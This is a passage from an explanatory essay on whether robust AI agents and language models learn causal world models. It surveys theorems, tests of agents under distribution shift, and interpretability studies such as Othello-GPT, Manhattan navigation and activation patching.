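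Nastl and Hardt's results don't contradict Richens and Everitt, because the predictors had no information about what had changed and were measured on accuracy rather than regret. But the results do show that we can't infer causal knowledge from good performance in new places, since a predictor that relied partly on symptoms performed at least as well there as one that used only causes.

### Replies to Nastl and Hardt

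Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the results to hidden common causes whose distribution differs between domains. In the clinic where physicians give older patients a different treatment, hair colour has no effect on recovery. But if the records leave out age, grey hair partly indicates it, so a predictor that uses hair colour is more accurate at a clinic with older patients than one that ignores it. Reddy and colleagues prove that in such cases a predictor needs relationships specific to each domain as well as those that stay the same everywhere.

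*When Shifts Happen*, the slides for a later talk, reports the accuracy of several methods in new domains. Boosted decision trees reached 69.9 per cent with causal features, 76.7 per cent with arguably causal features and 77.0 per cent with all features. A neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features (73.8 per cent) than with all features (73.3 per cent). So most of the improvement came from adding plausible causes that the strictest list had left out, and the benefit of the remaining features was small and inconsistent.

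Causal predictors do outperform non-causal ones under some shifts. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives a hypothetical example about lung cancer risk. In it, a non-causal model makes smaller errors than a causally constrained one in an observational study but larger errors in a clinical trial. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) explains that when there are hidden common causes, causal predictors are best for some shifts and predictors based on correlations are best for others.

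Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, calculate when causal knowledge helps a learner that has plenty of old data and a few cases from the new domain. In one of their examples, the learner has to predict skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. One symptom is known to look different in that population, but a second may or may not. The learner can therefore predict from the causes alone or from the causes and the second symptom, and it has to choose between these two predictors by testing them on the new cases.

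For linear predictors, Kostin and colleagues prove that the learner can reliably benefit if the better predictor's average squared error is lower by at least roughly log(k)/n, where k is the number of candidate predictors and n is the number of new cases. No method can reliably exploit a smaller difference. With ten times as many cases, the learner could therefore exploit a difference a tenth as large. Kostin and colleagues also show that large changes to the causal mechanisms produce large differences between the candidates.

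These replies suggest that a tester should use large shifts and aim them at the correlations a non-causal system would rely on. A test on data from another hospital or year may do neither.

### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

After a limited number of tests, we may want to predict what the agent would do under an intervention that nobody has tried. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how much we can infer from its past behaviour. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model and chooses what that model implies is best. They also assume that, in the environment where we observed it, the agent has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions, and that we know the effects of every decision it could have made there.

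Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Treatment 0 helps 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 helps 60 per cent. Then some patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a given level. Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that fit all the earlier observations equally well but make different predictions for these patients. The table shows the percentage of patients each treatment would help.

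| | Before the drug, both models | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Treatment 1 | 60 | 80 | 40 |

An AI with the first model would now choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. We can't tell from an AI's past behaviour which model it has.

We can still limit the possibilities. Before the drug, 40 per cent of patients already had the given blood pressure. Treatment 1 helped all of them and treatment 0 helped half. We have never seen how the other 60 per cent would respond at that blood pressure, so either treatment might help all of them or none. An AI with correct beliefs about the old patients could therefore expect treatment 1 to help anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of the new ones, and treatment 0 anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. These ranges overlap, so we can't rule out either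 choice.

If 80 per cent of the patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same results among them, the ranges would be 80 to 100 per cent and 40 to 60 per cent, and we would know that the AI would choose treatment 1. With these results, the ranges stop overlapping once more than two thirds of patients already have the given blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues prove that a condition of this kind is exact for interventions that fix variables. Whenever it fails, there are two models that fit the same observations but lead to different choices.

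Observing the AI in more environments can narrow the ranges. But if we tell it that the causes of blood pressure have changed but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice. Knowing how common each blood pressure is in the new population helps, but not always enough. When Bellot and colleagues raised the share of the population with high blood pressure from 40 to 90 per cent without saying why, they still couldn't rule out either treatment. Predictions are even weaker if the AI's beliefs are slightly wrong, if it doesn't always choose what it thinks best, or if it pursues something other than the stated utility.

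A tester can use this result to decide which tests to add. If an intervention fixes a variable at a value it nearly always had in earlier tests, those tests may already determine the agent's choice under that intervention. If the value was rare, the tester should try the intervention. But the result can't show that an agent has a causal model, because it assumes that a causal model describes the agent's choices.

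The ranges are wide partly because Bellot and colleagues allow hidden common causes, such as a patient's general fitness. A tester who builds the environment can include every common cause in the list of variables, as Richens and Everitt's theorem requires, and can then learn more from past behaviour.

### Variables the tester leaves out

Testers can also misjudge a system's robustness by overlooking a variable. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) studies attempts to predict a language model's errors in a new setting before anyone has marked its answers there. A common method is to give more weight to the old questions that resemble the new ones. This works only if the method accounts for every difference that matters. Some differences, such as who wrote a text, aren't in the text, and others disappear when a computer turns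 the text into numbers.

Suppose a language model gets 10 per cent of easy questions wrong and 50 per cent of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of each. Its error rate on the test is 30 per cent. In the new setting, four fifths of the questions are hard, so the true error rate is 42 per cent. A method that can't distinguish hard questions from easy ones can't detect this change, so it still predicts 30 per cent.

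Lin and colleagues limit how far such a prediction can be wrong:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu$$

The tester can estimate σ, which measures how badly the known variables predict errors, and ν, which measures how uneven the weights are. The other three quantities describe the omitted variables: how much they would help predict the errors (C_Y), how much they would help explain the shift (C_D), and how closely these two effects are related (ρ). In the example, ρ and ν are 1, σ is about 0.46, C_Y is about 0.44 and C_D is 0.6. The limit is therefore 0.12, exactly the difference between 30 and 42 per cent.

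Lin and colleagues tried this on GPT-4.1, using a set of competition mathematics problems and two altered versions of the set. One version changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic needed to solve the problems. The usual method underestimated GPT-4.1's errors on both versions, and by more when the logic had changed. Lin and colleagues expected that GPT-4.1 had seen the original problems in training, so memory may explain part of the difference.

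Without marked answers from the new setting, a tester can't calculate ρ, C_Y and C_D and has to choose plausible values. A tester faces the same difficulty when extending results from 300 random interventions to the interventions users will make. The tester might match the two sets by how many variables each intervention changes, but the important property is whether the intervention breaks a correlation the language model relies on.

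### Building a better test

A tester can avoid many of these problems by inventing a small environment, such as a simulated machine with five yes-or-no parts. A program chooses the causal graph and the probabilities at random and gives the parts nonsense names, so no existing text describes the machine. Five parts allow only 1,024 combinations of local interventions, so the tester can try them all. The tester knows the mechanisms but hides them and the program's code from the language model.

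Next, the tester fixes the list of variables and the utility in writing. For example, the language model might earn a point for correctly guessing whether one part of the machine, the target, is on. To meet the theorem's conditions, the list must include every common cause, the guess must not affect the machine, and the language model must not see the target.

The language model then has to learn how the machine works, so the tester could train it on records of the machine running normally and running with a single part held fixed. Training stops before the tests, and each test takes place in a new conversation without the records. If the records stayed in the prompt, success would show only that the language model can work out a causal model when it needs one.

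The tester should leave some kinds of intervention out of the training entirely. These could include every flip, every change to two or more parts, and every change to one chosen part. Each of the other four parts can be fixed at either of two values, so the training would cover eight interventions plus normal running. That leaves 1,015 combinations that the language model has never seen.

The training must still contain enough information to work out what these changes do, or even a perfect learner could fail. Suppose a learner has seen that the light doesn't respond when somebody sets the pump by coin toss. If the two otherwise usually agree, and the learner knows that nothing hidden affects both, it can conclude that the light starts the pump, even though it has never seen anyone set the light.

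For each test, the tester announces the intervention and records the language model's guess before the model sees any results. Some tests should be mixtures close to a switch point. In world A, for example, the earlier test with the light hidden and fixed on has its switch point at q = 5/9. If a perfect agent guesses "off" at q = 0.54 and "on" at q = 0.57, its guesses show that the pump runs with a probability between 0.88 and 0.93. These tests measure probability finely, but a wrong guess at either point adds less than 0.03 to regret. The tester should also include mixtures further from the switch point. A wrong guess adds 0.19 at q = 0.45 and 0.26 at q = 0.7.

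Because the tester knows the mechanisms, they can calculate the regret of each guess exactly. A language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester should repeat each test. If it guesses wrongly in 3 of 20 repeats at q = 0.7, its estimated regret there is 0.15 × 0.26, or about 0.04. The tester should report the highest regret as well as the average.

The tester then reconstructs a causal model from the language model's choices in half of the tests and compares it with the real machine. The reconstructed model should also predict the language model's choices in the other half, including its mistakes. If it doesn't, it only summarizes the choices used to build it.

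### A new utility and an observational rival

By Theorem 3, the correct causal model can also be used with other utilities, so the tester can change the payoffs without further training. In world A with the light fixed off, the pump runs with probability 0.3, so "off" is the best guess when every correct answer earns 1 point. If a correct "on" earns 3 points instead, guessing "on" earns 0.9 points on average and "off" earns 0.7. A system that stored only the best guess for each intervention would still choose "off".

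This check is stricter than Theorem 2. A system that only looked up its actions in a giant table of best actions would satisfy Theorem 2, but it would fail once the payoffs changed.

The tester should also give every test to a rival program that has all the observed frequencies but treats setting a variable the same as observing it. In world B with the light fixed off, this program predicts "off", as it would on ordinary days, and has a regret of 0.2. In world A it has no regret when somebody fixes the light, because the pump responds the same way whether or not somebody has set the light. Passing that test in world A is therefore not evidence of causal knowledge.

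A new utility can reveal the difference. Suppose the system now has to guess whether the light is on in world A without seeing it. A correct "on" earns 3 points and a correct "off" earns 1. The tester fixes the pump off. The rival assigns a probability of 0.125 to the light being on, because that is how often the light is on when the pump is off on ordinary days, so it guesses "off" and earns 0.5 on average. But switching off the pump doesn't affect the light, which is still on half the time, so guessing "on" would earn 1.5 on average.

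How difficult the tests are for the rival matters more than how many there are. A rival with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests will pass them all 12 per cent of the time, while one with a 50 per cent chance will do so about once in a million attempts. The tester should therefore favour tests that the rival usually fails, and should add other rivals, such as a program that copies the best response to the most similar intervention in the training data.

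Benchmarks such as ReplaySCM and ACED include parts of this test, but neither tests decisions about an announced change to a system the language model has already learned.

### What each outcome would support

| Outcome | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| Low regret, but the observational rival does as well | The language model copes with these shifts, which don't require causal knowledge |
| Low regret on the kinds of intervention in the training, high regret on the others | It has learned how to respond to particular changes |
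| Low regret on the new kinds too, where the rivals fail, and a reconstructed model close to the real machine | Somebody can reconstruct an approximate causal model of this machine from its choices, within a stated error |
| The same, and low regret under new payoffs | It can also use what it has learned for other decisions about the machine |
| High regret, but a reconstructed model that predicts its further choices | It acts as if it had a false causal model |
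| High regret, and no causal model that predicts its choices | The test gives no support for a causal model, but does not show that it lacks one |

Even the best outcome would support a claim only about this machine and the kinds of intervention tested. The tester could try all 1,024 combinations but only a sample of the mixtures, so the claim about mixtures would be statistical, for example that regret exceeds 0.1 in fewer than 1 per cent of mixtures drawn in the stated way. To claim that a language model generally learns causal models of such machines, the tester would have to repeat the test on many randomly generated machines. Trying more interventions on each machine would not make up for testing too few machines.

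### When the language model fails

Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a language model that has learned how the machine works can still misread the announcement, make an arithmetic mistake or avoid a guess that seems risky. The tester can check for these problems by repeating the failed tests with the true causal graph and probabilities in the prompt. If the language model still fails, it has trouble with the instructions or the calculation, and the original failure is weak evidence of what it had learned. Giving it a calculator would help to tell which.

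If the language model succeeds once it is given the true causal model, it probably either hadn't learned the mechanisms or couldn't recall them in a new conversation. The tester can then ask about one mechanism at a time, such as how often the pump runs when somebody switches on the light. Right answers would suggest that the language model knows the separate mechanisms but doesn't combine them when it has to decide. Wrong answers would be better evidence that it never learned them, especially if it can answer similar questions about other facts from the same training.

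## If a causal model can be read off the behaviour, is it inside the language model?

Suppose a language model passes every test on the invented machine, and a tester reconstructs an accurate causal model of the machine from the language model's choices. We still don't know whether the language model contains that causal model or only behaves as if it did.

Richens and Everitt call a robust agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model because we can work out either from the other. For example, we can calculate the pump's probability of 0.9 in world A from the engineer's switch point of 5/9, and vice versa. But an engineer who had memorised the rule "guess 'on' above 5/9" might never have thought about how often the pump runs.

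Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires "understanding", by which they mean having learned a causal model. They argue that people could always extract a causal model they can read from a controller that is capable and robust enough. They see this as useful because a program like AlphaFold can predict the shapes of proteins accurately, yet it hasn't improved our understanding of the underlying biochemistry.

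### The tester chooses the variables

*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* objects that the term "world model" is misleading. It argues that the term implies a particular structure, in which a separate part of the agent represents the world and the agent uses that part when it thinks. The theorem shows only that a tester can reconstruct a causal model by querying the agent. The reconstruction also uses variables the tester picked, whereas an agent's own model should have its own variables.

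The pump example shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose one tester describes world A by the light and the pump, and another by the light and whether the two devices match. The second tester can intervene to make them match, for example by rigging the pump to copy the light. If an engineer decides perfectly under both testers' interventions, the first tester reconstructs an arrow from the light to the pump, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. The second reconstructs an arrow from the light to matching, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7. Both reconstructions are right and make the same predictions about the machine. But if each one showed what was inside the engineer, the engineer would have to contain both, and another for every other suitable list of variables.

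Richens and colleagues accept the main point of this objection for their theorem about agents with many goals. They write that the theorem proves the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and that it supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The objection therefore blocks the inference from a causal model that somebody could reconstruct to one that the language model uses, but not the earlier inference from robust behaviour to a model that could be reconstructed.

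### The parallel with utility functions

The *Illustrated Summary* compares the theorem to a 1940s result about preferences by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose somebody prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. An economist offers them a choice between tea and a lottery that gives coffee with probability q and water otherwise, then raises q until they switch to the lottery. If they switch at q = 0.7, and we give coffee a utility of 1 and water 0, then tea has a utility of 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy a few consistency axioms, utilities found this way predict all their choices between lotteries.

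The economist has found a switch point, just as the tester does with the engineer. But the theorem implies only that the person chooses as if they multiplied utilities by probabilities. It doesn't imply that they actually do this, or that the number 0.7 exists anywhere in their brain.

The parallel is less exact when it comes to truth. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the older result to derive people's beliefs as well as their utilities from their choices. Richens and colleagues point out that such a theorem can assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. If the agent values every outcome equally, random choices are as good as any others whatever it believes, so it need not have learned anything about its environment.

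Their own theorem, like Richens and Everitt's, starts from the agent's success rather than its consistency. If an engineer's regret stays low under every mixture of interventions, the engineer must somehow have acquired information about the real machine. This is a good reason to say that a robust agent has learned the causal structure, if "learned" means only that it has acquired the information.

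### A table with every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Each time someone says something to it, the machine looks up the conversation so far and gives the next line. We couldn't tell it from a person by talking to it, but Block held that all the intelligence it showed belonged to its programmers.

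A small version for the pump stores a guess for each pair of interventions and each mixing proportion, in steps of 0.01. For the light fixed on in world A, its guess is "off" for proportions up to 0.55 and "on" from 0.56. If it rounds the announced proportion to the nearest step, the guess switches at 0.555 instead of 5/9, and its regret in this test never exceeds 0.001. A tester who found that switch point would calculate that the pump runs with probability 0.901.

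With enough such tests, someone could reconstruct the whole causal model from the table's choices, so the table has one in that sense. If its makers included causal questions, it also has one in the weakest sense, because it answers those questions correctly. But it has none in the strongest sense, because nothing inside it represents the light's effect on the pump. If someone installed a less sensitive sensor, the table's owner would have to correct each affected entry separately, while an engineer with a causal model would change one number and recalculate.

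Whoever filled in the table might have calculated the entries from a causal model, in which case the causal model was in their head. Or they might have found each entry by trial and error, in which case nobody ever had the causal model, even though the table contains all the information in that model.

### Is there room for the table?

A common reply is that no real network could hold such a table. Suppose the table covers every mixture of two combinations of local interventions, in steps of 0.01. With ten yes-or-no variables, it needs about 54 trillion entries, or nearly 7 terabytes at one bit each. With twenty variables, it needs about 6 × 10²⁵ entries, far more than any computer can store. A causal model of twenty variables needs at most 160 probabilities if no variable has more than three direct causes. A network that is robust in an environment of this size must therefore calculate its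 answers in some compact way, and a causal model is very compact.

This reply holds only if the network is robust under all those mixtures. If it has only passed 300 tests, a much smaller collection of stored answers and rules of thumb might explain its record. The reply also requires the compact method to be a causal model. A network could instead store a list of switch points, or use many overlapping rules that together give the right answers even though none of them corresponds to an arrow.

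The argument from size is also weakest for the small machines that testers can check most thoroughly. For the machine with five parts, the table needs only about 52 million entries, or 6.5 megabytes, which a large language model has room to store. A better argument for small machines is that the training left out most of the interventions, so the language model had no chance to memorise the right responses to them.

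### Does it matter what is inside?

For some purposes, a reconstructed causal model may be all we need. Richens and colleagues note that many proposals for making AI safe depend on an accurate model of the environment, for example to check whether a plan would cause harm. Supervisors may lack such a model when an agent knows more than they do, but they could then extract one from the agent. The extracted model is equally useful for checking plans whether the agent stored its knowledge as a graph or a table.

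But a language model's internals do affect what we can expect in situations nobody has tested. A system that looks up answers and a system that calculates them could make the same choices in 300 tests and different ones in the next. If we found that a language model calculated its choices from a causal model, we would have a reason to expect low regret under similar untested interventions. Looking inside may also reveal knowledge that doesn't show in its behaviour. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method might miss what an agent knows if it has a good model but plans badly with it.

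Philosophers disagree about how much a system's internal workings matter. Block's example supports the view that two systems can behave identically even though only one is intelligent. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does. His view suggests that a robust agent has causal beliefs however it works. In *From Task Structures to World Models* (2024), the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul take a position in between. They grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which comes from the task of predicting words, and ask how far this knowledge includes the structured world models that people have. Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson replied that language models don't know anything.

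Experiments can show whether a network's internal state carries information about causes and whether its answers depend on that information. They cannot settle the part of this dispute that is about what to call knowledge.

### A board inside a network

The best-known experiments of this kind, from 2022, used Othello-GPT. In Othello, players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a single move can change many squares. The researchers trained Othello-GPT, a network with 25 million parameters, on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The training data did not include the rules or any depiction of the board.

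They then fitted a probe, a simple function that predicts the state of each square from the network's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a game). The probe was accurate, so the activations carry information about the board. To test whether the network uses this information, they changed the activations until the probe's prediction for a certain disc switched to the other colour. They then ran the rest of the network and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions changed to match, even for boards that no legal game could produce.

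*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* compares the network to a bird that calls out legal moves and turns out to keep a grid of seeds showing the current game. Changing the network's activations is like moving a seed to see whether the bird calls out a different move. The giant table would fail this test because it has no internal record of the game to change.

Richens and Everitt describe the network's representation as "much like a causal model". The experiment supports part of that description. Changing a disc in the activations is like intervening on a square, and the network's predictions change as the rules require. But this tests only the link from the board to the legal moves, and a causal model of the game must also include the link from each move to the next board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports some evidence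 for this second link from earlier work, which found that the activations also show which discs each move turns over, and that the network updates its representation of the board before using it to predict legal moves.

Someone still has to say what the activations stand for. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which argues that the network has learned an internal model of the board and the rules, calls these assignments bridge principles. They state which symbol stands for which square and how a list of moves produces a board. The choice of bridge principles can affect the results. Vafa, Chang and colleagues explain in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) that probes give different results if they test for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The network apparently did not use the variables its makers first had in mind.

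Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without using labelled boards for the matching. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work. It shows that the original result isn't limited to one network, but matching features to the board can't show that a network uses those features.

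Jennifer Lin and three co-authors studied how the original network updates its board, and concluded in the title of their 2024 post that *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*. According to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), they found, for example, a neuron that responds when a move traps discs and then changes the colour of those discs in the network's representation. A collection of such rules could keep the board correct in nearly every game without any general statement of the rules of Othello. It would be closer to a causal model than a table is, because each rule applies to many positions, but it could fail in positions that none of the rules fits.

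Cao and colleagues tested whether the network's activations differ when a move breaks the rules. They fed it games that contained illegal moves and measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. A score based on this distance was higher for a random illegal move than for a random legal one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Probes trained on labelled examples accurately distinguished legal from illegal moves. They say that these results are only correlations, and leave testing the effects of changing the activations to later work.

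### Good predictions from an incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for journeys in Manhattan. They showed that the networks had no coherent model of the city's streets, even though they nearly always predicted a legal turn and a probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations.

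Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same next turns. Vafa and colleagues checked whether the networks treated such routes alike. They also simulated detours by replacing some of each network's turns with random legal ones, then checked whether the network could still reach the destination. All figures are percentages.

| Training journeys | Next turn legal | Intersection readable by probe | Two routes to the same place treated alike | Valid journeys, 10% of turns replaced | Valid journeys, 75% replaced |
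|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100 | 91 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest routes with varying traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Random wandering | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 74 |

They also reconstructed a street map from the third network's directions. The map contained streets with impossible directions and others that would have had to pass above neighbouring streets. When they added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, the reconstruction was much closer to Manhattan, so a few errors in the directions can't explain the result.

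The findings for the first two networks agree with the general idea behind the theorems, since these networks had no coherent map and small changes to their journeys exposed this. The third network completed every journey when 10 per cent of the turns were random, so a tester who stopped there would have called it robust. But half the time it treated two routes to the same place differently.

The training data mattered in Othello too. A network trained on random games treated different openings alike when they led to the same board. A network trained on championship games mostly did not, and it failed when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. Probes and counts of legal moves had shown little difference between the two networks.

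However, incoherent maps aren't inevitable. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the Manhattan experiment with a different training objective. The best network treated routes to the same place alike 71 per cent of the time, and its reconstructed map was more consistent with the real one.

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks can apply what they have learned to a new task. They trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems until its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it further on examples of the force between a planet and its sun, and looked for a formula that described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and the distance between them. The network's answers fitted a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula was the cosine of the cosine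 of a multiple of one mass, which left out distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

Kepler predicted ordinary orbits without Newton's law by fitting ellipses. The network never had to predict what would happen if somebody doubled a planet's mass, so it didn't need a model that could predict the effects of such changes, and the theorems give no reason to expect one.

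The same study suggests what networks learn instead. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct Othello boards, it often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered "enough of" the board for its original task. A probe can't easily detect this, because several different descriptions of the board may be readable from the same activations, and probing doesn't show which one the network uses.

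### Moving an answer from one question to another

The experiments so far used small networks that learned a single game, city or set of orbits. In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) looked inside general language models as they answered causal questions. Yu and Zhou had found that language models often do worse on CLadder's questions when placeholders such as X₁ replace the variable names. *Vernier* examines whether the models lose information when the names are removed or still have it but fail to use it.

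The main experiment used activation patching. Yu ran the language model Qwen2.5-7B on a question with the original names and saved its activations at the final word, at a layer about four fifths of the way through the network. Yu then ran the version with placeholders, replaced the activations at the same point with the saved ones, and let the network finish. The model's accuracy rose from 53.5 to 60.5 per cent, close to the 61.5 per cent it scored with the original names. Its answer matched the one it had given with the original names 97 per cent of the time. When Yu inserted activations from an unrelated question instead, the answers matched only 68.5 per cent of the time.

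The activations at that point therefore control the answer, but they needn't contain a causal model. The network may already have computed its yes-or-no answer by this late point, so copying the activations may only copy that answer. Consistent with this, activations from a question with the opposite answer pushed the network towards the opposite answer. Accuracy was so close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing that many of the copied answers were also wrong.

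Yu also trained the model on both versions of the questions. Afterwards, a probe could identify the original variable names from the placeholder version 69.5 per cent of the time, up from 48. Yu concludes that the placeholders hadn't erased the relevant information and that the model had learned to use it. But the altered questions still contain clues. The alarm clock story, for example, still mentions "ringing" and "silent", so a probe could identify the story without any information about its causal structure.

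After this training, the model answered 87 per cent of new CLadder questions correctly with the original names and 89 per cent with placeholders. In Clarke and colleagues' tests, a simple classifier that relied on shortcuts in the wording also reached 87 per cent, so these scores don't show causal reasoning either. Yu states that the method doesn't prove the model has learned a causal algorithm that people could interpret.

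### Maps flexible enough to find anything

A more ambitious method tests whether a network carries out a specific algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a version that searches for each of the algorithm's variables in combinations of neurons rather than in individual neurons.

Suppose a network receives two pairs of letters and has to say whether both pairs match or neither does. An algorithm could check whether each pair matches, then compare the two results. For AA and BC, the results are yes and no, so the answer is no. For DE and FF, the first result is no. If we copy that first result into the run on AA and BC, the algorithm now has no and no, so its answer changes to yes. Researchers look for a part of the network's activations that has this effect when they copy it between runs. If the network's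 answers change as the algorithm's would for nearly all pairs of inputs, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

The conclusion depends on how researchers may match activations to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be as complicated as we like, we can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. One condition is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible enough mapping can then identify the input from its activations, compute the algorithm itself, and select activations that make the network give the required answer.

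They confirmed this with untrained language models. The task was to complete sentences like "After Ann and Bob left the shop, Bob gave a book to" with the right name. The models couldn't do this, but a flexible mapping still matched them with 100 per cent accuracy to an algorithm for the task. The mapping supplied the causal structure, much as the programmers supplied the intelligence of Block's machine.

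Researchers usually avoid this problem by allowing only linear mappings, which are much less able to create a match by themselves. But that assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some of it isn't stored that way. A linear search could therefore miss a causal model that is there. A compromise is to compare how complicated a mapping each network needs. As the language models were trained, simpler mappings became enough for a perfect match, so training did add something that the mapping previously had to supply.

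Richens and colleagues raise a different worry. To confirm that a representation is a world model, researchers alter the representation and check that the agent's behaviour changes consistently. But by Richens and Everitt's theorem, consistent behaviour under interventions implies a causal model, so assuming such behaviour would amount to assuming that the agent has one. The worry is justified where researchers assume that an agent would respond consistently to changes they haven't tried, but not where they have made the changes and measured the response.

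For the invented machine, a tester could look for the effect of a single arrow. Suppose the machine works like world A and the tester finds a simple function of the activations that gives 0.9, the probability that the pump runs when somebody fixes the light on. The tester then changes the activations so that the function gives 0.6. If the language model calculates its choices from this number, its switch point with the light fixed on should move from 5/9 to 5/6. On ordinary days with the light hidden, it should now guess "off", because the pump would run only 45 per cent of the time. With the light fixed off, its switch point should stay at 5/7. A stored table wouldn't produce this pattern. The tester could also repeat the search on an untrained network to check that the function itself wasn't producing the result. The Othello experiments changed the state of the board and Yu's experiment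 moved an answer between questions, but neither altered a mechanism in this way.
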